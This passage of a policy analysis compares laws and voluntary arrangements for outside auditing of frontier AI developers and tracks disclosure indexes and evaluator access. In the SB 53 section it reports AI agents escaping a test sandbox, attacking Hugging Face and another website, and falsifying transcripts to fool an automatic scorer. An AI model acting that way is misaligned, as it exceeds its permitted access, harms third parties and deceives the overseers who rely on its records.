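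The AI Act gives the Commission stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model, and order a developer to withdraw it from the market. It can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model on its behalf, and it can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These experts would be the first evaluators of frontier models whom the developer did not choose and could not refuse to invite back. The effect of this power depends on whether the AI Office uses it, and the case against X suggests that enforcement could be slow.

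### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not require an outside audit. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to "using third parties to assess" catastrophic risks, but the developer chooses that approach. When it releases a model, the developer must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. It could lawfully report that none were, if that were true and consistent with its framework.

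SB 53 does make dishonesty riskier. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. It must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. An outside evaluator who compares the public and private versions of a risk report, as METR did at Anthropic, could produce the kind of evidence a prosecutor would need, but SB 53 does not require developers to give evaluators access.

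New York came closer with its RAISE Act, which originally required a yearly independent audit, with a copy sent to the state's homeland security division, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It also banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law contains neither provision, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes the removal of the audit requirement to months of negotiations under heavy industry influence. The final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates an office in the state's financial regulator with the power to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That office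 could tighten some of the details later.

Illinois kept its audit. Under SB 315, large developers must retain an outside auditor every year from January 2028. The text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor several protections that evaluators have struggled to negotiate for themselves:

- The auditor sees all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes.
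- Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the result.
- The report must describe any material deviation from the law and assess whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the safety framework.
- The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as Gujarat's plants did before the experiment there. It can also restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. These are sensible precautions against theft, but an auditor without notes will find it hard to defend a disputed finding a year later.

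Redaction is a more serious weakness. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The act is inconsistent on this point. One section exempts any unredacted report in the state's possession from public-records requests, while another entitles officials only to the redacted version, even when they ask for the report. The developer must keep an unredacted copy while it deploys the model and for five years afterward, so a court might be able to obtain it in a lawsuit, but the attorney general would first have to suspect something the developer was allowed to redact.

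The audit's subject is also narrow, since it covers only whether the developer complied with the part of the Act on safety frameworks, and the developer writes its own framework. But that part also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so on a natural reading an auditor would have to consider whether the developer's public account of its risks was honest. This goes much further than checking whether staff followed a procedure. How auditors and the attorney general interpret the audit's scope on this point may matter more than any other detail of the law.

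| Law | Outside scrutiny required | Does a regulator get the full report? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yearly audit | No | $1,500 per violation per day |
| EU Digital Services Act | Yearly audit | Yes | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act and Code | Evaluation for Code signatories, with exceptions; the AI Office can also send experts | The AI Office can demand it | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
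| California, SB 53 | None | No audit to report | $1 million |
| New York State, RAISE Act (from 2027) | None | No audit to report | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Yearly audit | No explicit right | $1 million, then $3 million |

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that set standards for third-party audits and independent assessments of AI systems, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026). Standards could make voluntary audits easier to compare, and legislators could refer to them if they later decide to make audits compulsory.

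### Why California did not require a report on the Hugging Face attack

According to the state, California's law on reporting AI incidents did not apply to the attack by OpenAI's agents. Jonathan Snow of the governor's emergency services office told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", and New York and Illinois use the same definition. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, go through it piece by piece. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury or a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion of property. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and the financial damage was limited. The remaining category needs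 no injury, but it applies only if three conditions hold together:

- the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring;
- it did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour;
- the episode demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena think the middle condition was arguably met, because OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking in a closed environment, not deception of OpenAI. Some accounts, however, attribute the gap to this condition. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the law as expressly excluding the kind of safety test OpenAI was running, but the exclusion is narrower than that.

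They were less sure about deception, because in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. The falsified transcripts that Wijk and colleagues found did not become public until 16 days after Snow gave his answer at the hearing. The transcripts strengthen the case for reporting, though a lawyer could argue that the automatic scorer the agents were trying to fool is not part of a developer's "controls or monitoring".

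The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. A cyberattack without human oversight is one of the kinds of conduct the law addresses, but this one did far less than $1 billion in damage. People can disagree about whether it showed that a larger attack had become more likely, and the developer makes that judgment first. A missing report under California's law is therefore ambiguous, as it is under New York City's. Outsiders can't tell whether the company had no incident or decided that its incident didn't count.

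Even if SB 53 had required a report, the state would have learned little from it. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Developers have 15 days to file it, compared with 72 hours in New York and Illinois, and it is exempt from public-records requests. OpenAI told the public within a day of connecting the attack to its agents, so in this case voluntary disclosure was faster and more detailed than SB 53 would have required.

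But Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping it quiet. A reporting law is more useful when no victim has spoken publicly. Mission Local notes that Reuters later tied OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

Arnold and Llerena would require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in dangerous fields, or expose a failure of safeguards, even if no one has been hurt. They also want regulators to have the power to investigate, because the important questions often become clear only after an incident. They warn that if a developer must report its risk assessments but the law sets no minimum for them, it can reduce what it has to report by assessing less. Lyon and Maxwell's model of greenwashing has the same implication. The warning also applies to SB 53's summaries of internal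 risk.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, says that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. SB 1047 would also have required yearly third-party audits, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024 after OpenAI's leaders and others opposed it. Wiener was running for Congress when he made the claim and has an obvious interest in it. Still, OpenAI now wants SB 53 strengthened, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

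### Federal arrangements and proposals

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary agreements. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The White House also runs a scheme in which developers can submit models for review up to 30 days before release. Scripps News reports that the government has not published which models are eligible or how the review works.

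Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objected to such a scheme while the administration was still considering it, arguing that a review which cannot stop a release is not meaningful oversight and that a working group designed with the companies under review would not be independent. The first objection is a little too strong, because government testers have found flaws that developers then fixed. The secrecy is harder to excuse, because a developer loses nothing by withholding a model if outsiders don't know which models the government reviewed.

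The White House accord of September 2026, whose participants include Google, Meta, xAI and OpenAI, extends the voluntary approach to private evaluators. It should raise the penalty for refusing evaluators altogether, since a company that refused would break a public promise to the government. It does much less to stop a company from admitting evaluators on poor terms, because it doesn't specify how they should conduct reviews.

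In July, Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body to test advanced models before release. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. The industry would fund the body, the government would oversee it, and independent experts would staff it. Scripps News reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating such a body, with or without the administration, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was considering a similar agency.

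Collective funding, like Gujarat's central fund, would make evaluators less dependent on any one developer, though not on the industry as a whole. The companies also have to agree on what to test, and House Speaker Mike Johnson sees no consensus among them. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against the idea. If Meta stayed out of a voluntary body, only its rivals would face the consequences of bad findings. A government could solve that problem by making membership compulsory, which the companies can't do themselves.

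In Congress, a bipartisan discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would require large developers to hire independent verification organisations licensed by the government. DLA Piper also lists a new Virginia law that only tells officials to study the idea. Licensing would let the government remove a lenient auditor from the market, but developers would still choose among the rest.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), outlining legislation that includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are meant to control. Sacks has a point, because Anthropic already hosts METR and complying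 would cost it less than it would cost a company starting from nothing. However, the usual revenue threshold of $500 million would exempt small competitors, and a power to halt training could hurt Anthropic as badly as any other company.

### What a legal duty adds, and when it becomes a shield

A developer can let a voluntary audit contract expire after a bad report, but under SB 315 it can be punished for failing to have the audit performed, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The developer could replace the auditor, but the next one would read the previous report and ask what had changed. This is the main way even a modest mandate improves on METR's present position.

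Legislatures can also withdraw access. California's legislature passed an audit requirement, but the governor vetoed it. New York enacted one and removed it before it took effect. Illinois' requirement won't begin for another year, and Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration strongly opposes such state laws. An audit duty is more stable than a contract once it is in force, but frontier developers and their opponents still have a year to contest the Illinois requirement before it begins.

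If a regulator who can impose fines receives the unredacted report, a damaging finding can hurt the developer even if the public never sees it. This directly changes the deterrence condition. The EU's platform audits work this way. In Illinois, the developer's redactions also apply to the regulator's copy, so they can still reduce the chance that a damaging finding leads to a penalty.

The size of the penalty matters just as much. Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $10 billion, and an audit has a 27% chance of exposing a violation to someone who will punish it. The maximum Illinois fine for a first violation is $1 million, which makes the expected fine $270,000. Under the EU's AI Act, the maximum would be 3% of revenue, or $300 million, and the expected fine $81 million. This company takes in $1 million in less than an hour. If skipping a safety test let it release a model one day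 sooner, the Illinois fine alone would not deter it, though the attorney general's lawsuit and the headlines about it might.

A mandate without these features can protect a developer's reputation better than no mandate. For example, a developer's framework might promise outside evaluation "when available and feasible", the words OpenAI has used in its policy, and the developer might then admit no evaluators all year. An honest auditor could still find that the developer had substantially complied with its framework, and the developer could announce that it had passed an independent safety audit required by state law. Most readers would assume that someone had checked whether its models were safe.

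Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047, warning that it could create "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. The same criticism applies to the law he signed a year later, which also uses a computing threshold and requires less checking. Illinois provides a partial safeguard by requiring auditors to describe their methods and the kind of information they reviewed. If a developer leaves those descriptions unredacted, a careful reader can at least see that the company met audit criteria it had largely written itself.

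## Changes in AI developers' disclosure since 2023

Illinois will not require its first audits until 2028, so for now developers largely decide how much outsiders learn. They should be publishing more and admitting more evaluators if partial openness is widening, and doing less of both if it is collapsing. Ceremonial openness is harder to recognise, because access can grow without affecting a developer's decisions. Several groups have measured what developers publish, but nobody has similarly tracked the access they grant.

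### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The longest series of measurements is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities. A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which people build other products. A company earns one point for each of 100 yes-or-no criteria that its public disclosures about its flagship model meet. The criteria cover the data, labour and computing power used to build the model, the model itself and its risks, and how people use it.

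| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Source of answers | Public documents | Companies' own reports | Reports from 7 companies, public documents for 6 |
| Questions | Original 100 | Same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from the new method. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found that companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 questions while taking part. If each of those disclosures earned a point, the average without them would have been about 41, not far above the 2023 figure. The researchers published the new information, so the gain in disclosure was still real. It is good evidence that companies will reveal more when someone asks and publishes a ranking, but weaker evidence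 that they were becoming more open on their own.

The fall in 2025 is just as hard to interpret, because the questions became stricter. A company could once earn a point with a vague description of its model's capabilities, but now it has to list the ones it specifically worked to improve in the later stages of training. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) describes the lower average as a reversal of earlier progress. But only nine questions stayed the same, so the averages cannot show how much of the 17-point drop came from companies disclosing less. The 2025 average was also raised by IBM, which was unusually open and scored 95. The other 12 companies averaged about 36.

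Comparing companies is more informative, since all of them faced the new questions. Between 2024 and 2025, Anthropic lost 5 points, Google 6, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29, while IBM and the business software company Writer gained. Stricter questions alone would not explain why Meta lost nearly six times as many points as Anthropic. Anthropic still scored highest among the frontier developers, at 46, while xAI got 14 in its first assessment.

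The clearest declines are cases where a company stopped publishing specific information. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral were among those that stopped submitting reports.

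One company that declined told the researchers it was too busy, and another did not consider itself an AI developer. A third thought this kind of transparency was unsuitable for companies that sell mainly to businesses, although the three highest scorers in 2025 all do. Declining can lower a company's score even if it keeps publishing the same things. Corrections and clarifications from companies raised the 2025 average by nearly 10 points, so a company's score partly reflects how much effort it puts into answering.

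Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid the bottom but have little reason to aim for the top. This fits the repeated-access model's prediction for practices that have become common.

According to the 2025 index, five of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks, but Google and Meta did not. Only IBM published enough for an outsider to repeat its risk tests. Overall, the index offers some support for the prediction of collapse and very little for the prediction of widening. But it scored models that the companies had chosen by May 2025, before most of the expansion in evaluators' access.

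### Promises and safety grades

In 2023 and 2024, companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as outside testing and security. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on these commitments, using evidence they had made public by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

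Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence of protection, not that the company left its weights unprotected. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and some of the companies hardly train models at all. The White House had set up no system for checking compliance, so outsiders could rely only on what the companies published.

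These scores come from a single point in time, so they cannot show a trend. The 2025 transparency index found that 8 of the 13 companies it covered had disclosed how they protect their model weights, partly in response to the index. The two studies covered different companies and used different criteria, but this is one of the better signs that companies are publishing a wider range of information. Anthropic and Google both disclosed how they protect their weights, although they cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

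At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies made further commitments, including one to publish a safety framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of them had not done so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* concluded that the vague wording of the published frameworks makes it difficult to determine whether a company has kept its commitments, so they may be of little use to an auditor. The number of published policies has therefore grown faster than the number of commitments anyone can check, as one would expect if openness were becoming a formality.

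Seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), using 37 indicators in six areas. They drew on public documents and a survey of the companies. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Of the eight companies also graded in the previous edition, in late 2025, one improved, four got worse and three stayed the same. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C, but its score of 2.28 was just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+. The longer trend looks better. A forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, quotes a news report that in the first edition Anthropic got a C and none of the other five companies scored above D+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have therefore improved since 2024.

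These grades measure safety practices more than disclosure. The latest edition added indicators for military use and for companies' responses to serious incidents, so a company's grade could fall even if it disclosed as much as before. The experts also choose their own weights within each area, and the institute says it has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful.

The survey responses are a simpler measure of cooperation. Fortune (2025) reports that five of eight companies answered the survey for the late 2025 edition. In 2026 five of nine did, and xAI was among those that didn't, for the first time. The response rate fell slightly because Mistral was added to the companies surveyed.

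### Access for outside evaluators

Developers' treatment of evaluators has changed much more than their publications.

| Date | What evaluators could examine | What the public received |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release | METR had no right to publish its findings |
| Early 2024 | Outside groups tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for several weeks | Google's summary |
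| 2025 | METR read Anthropic's unredacted report on sabotage | METR's review and a lightly redacted version of the report |
| Spring 2026 | METR tested internal models at four companies | METR's conclusions, with the non-public evidence that the companies approved |
| August–October 2026 | METR spent 11 weeks studying how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating | METR's main conclusions, without most of the evidence it found most informative |
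| October–November 2026 | Anthropic admitted six embedded evaluators from METR, and OpenAI named four evaluating organisations | Mainly the terms of access so far |

In an early statement on its role, METR denied that its 2023 work was auditing, and it gave good reasons. It could not train GPT-4 further and never saw the final version before release. There was also no formal expectation that its findings would affect the release decision. METR then appears to have had no special access for about a year. Google DeepMind had given the UK AISI limited access to an unreleased model, but in 2024 this was the only recent case on the public record of a developer sharing one with a specialist evaluator. Google's other outside testers could turn off the safety filters on Gemini 1.5 Pro, but otherwise had only black-box access.

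By the spring of 2026, outside testing before release had become normal at the leading American developers. The Future of Life Institute lists the UK AISI as a tester of Claude Opus 4.7. Five organisations, including Apollo Research and SecureBio, tested GPT-5.5, and three tested Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta used at least eight outside organisations for Muse Spark, some to advise on biological risks. The institute found no public mention of such testing at DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral, and xAI's documentation for Grok 4.1 did not specify any. The Chinese developer Z.ai said it had commissioned none.

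Evaluators who gained wider access were not always free to publish their findings. Evaluators of GPT-5.5 needed OpenAI's approval to publish results obtained before its release, and Google had the final say over its public summary of outside evaluators' findings. OpenAI's staff had also begun using GPT-5.5 widely before the outside tests were completed, so the tests could inform the decision to release the model publicly but not the decision to use it internally. Meta had its outside tests completed before broad internal use, so OpenAI's order was avoidable.

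METR's access has grown quickly. Its study of the acceleration at Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks, which by a rough calculation is more than nine times as much work as its first embedded assessment there in March 2026. Access has clearly widened for a few evaluators. The public can read more independent conclusions, but has to take more of them on trust.

Anthropic denied the UK AISI a pre-release test of Claude Mythos 5.1 a month before it gave METR employee-level access, so access did not grow for every evaluator. A count of evaluators or contracts would not show this kind of substitution. METR can examine more of the company than the AISI could from outside, but the AISI is a government body and does not need Anthropic's cooperation to keep operating.

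Developers also did not initiate all of the expansion. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess the model's capabilities. The public release followed on 9 July. A company that agrees to such a request has not necessarily become more willing to be examined.

### Weakened commitments

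In September 2023 Anthropic promised to define the fourth level of its safety standards by the time its models reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections before it had fully defined the fourth level. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes a spokesperson who called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy set capability thresholds for the fourth level. The policy still lacked the detailed tests for warning signs promised in 2023.

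The change may have been sensible, since a policy written in 2023 was unlikely to anticipate every later model. But Anthropic's main list of revisions did not mention that it had dropped the promise, and readers had to find the change in a marked-up document linked from the same page. Breaking the policy carried no formal penalty, and the visible consequence for Anthropic was some critical press coverage.

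Google DeepMind and OpenAI also drew criticism that spring. Google DeepMind published a safety report for its flagship model weeks after release, and the first version, in April 2025, contained little detail. That month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. Obsolete links both cases to competition and gives no explanation from either company. Neither company seems to have suffered lasting harm, since both remained in the top three of the safety index.

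The most serious reversal is that by June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached their danger thresholds. Some argued that competitors might not pause. The argument has some merit, because a careful company that stops alone could lose its lead to a careless one. But if every company waits for the others to pause, the pledge no longer restrains any of them.

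The safety index's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets the index as evidence that the voluntary system has begun to weaken before governments have replaced it with anything lasting. Yet Anthropic kept its C+ and its first place. xAI's grade fell from D to F in the edition for which it ignored the survey, but the reviewers also criticised it for much worse things, including reports that its Grok chatbot had produced sexual images of minors.

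These cases suggest that the penalty for breaking a promise (P in the model of repeated access) is small for written commitments about safety and publication. They are weaker evidence about the penalty for expelling an evaluator, because no frontier developer is publicly known to have done that, and because journalists could explain an expulsion more easily than a revised clause in a long policy.

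The weaker pledges also reduce the value of better access. If METR found that a model had crossed a threshold at which its developer had once promised to pause, the developer could now accept the finding and cite a rival as its reason to continue. The old pledge would have required it to stop or openly break its word. Evaluators would learn more while their findings obliged the developer to do less, as the ceremonial account predicts. That account is not fully right, since Anthropic has corrected its reports after METR's criticism and disclosed an incident it found while preparing records for METR.

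### The limits of a three-year record

There have been only three plausible tests of whether partial openness survives an unfavourable finding, and no developer withdrew completely in any of them. Anthropic continued to work with METR after critical reviews in May and October 2026. OpenAI invited METR back after an embarrassing report in August, though for narrower work than METR had proposed.

Three cases in which access continued can't rule out a high risk of withdrawal. If developers ended access after half of all such findings, and the cases were independent, access would still continue in all three cases one time in eight (0.5³ = 0.125). With a withdrawal rate of 63%, this would happen about 5% of the time. The cases are also not independent, since two involve Anthropic and all three involve METR. None involved a finding that a model is too dangerous to use, which is probably the finding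 a developer would tolerate least.

Most of the growth in access came within a few months of the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 and the chief executives' promises in September, when developers had an unusually strong reason to appear open. If public attention moves elsewhere, the benefit of admitting evaluators and the penalty for excluding them could shrink.

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. *AI #195*, by the blogger Zvi, dates the offering to November. A company about to go public wants to reassure investors and has to disclose important risks to them. Afterwards, shareholders might press it to protect its secrets, or might sue if it conceals bad news. The offering could therefore increase or decrease evaluators' access, and data from before it cannot show which.

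The first useful evidence should come when the current arrangements expire. For example, the scope of Transluce's second assessment at OpenAI will be more informative if Transluce's first report is damaging. Keeping the transparency index's 2025 questions for several editions could also help, because changes in a company's score would then reflect changes in what it published, not in the questions.
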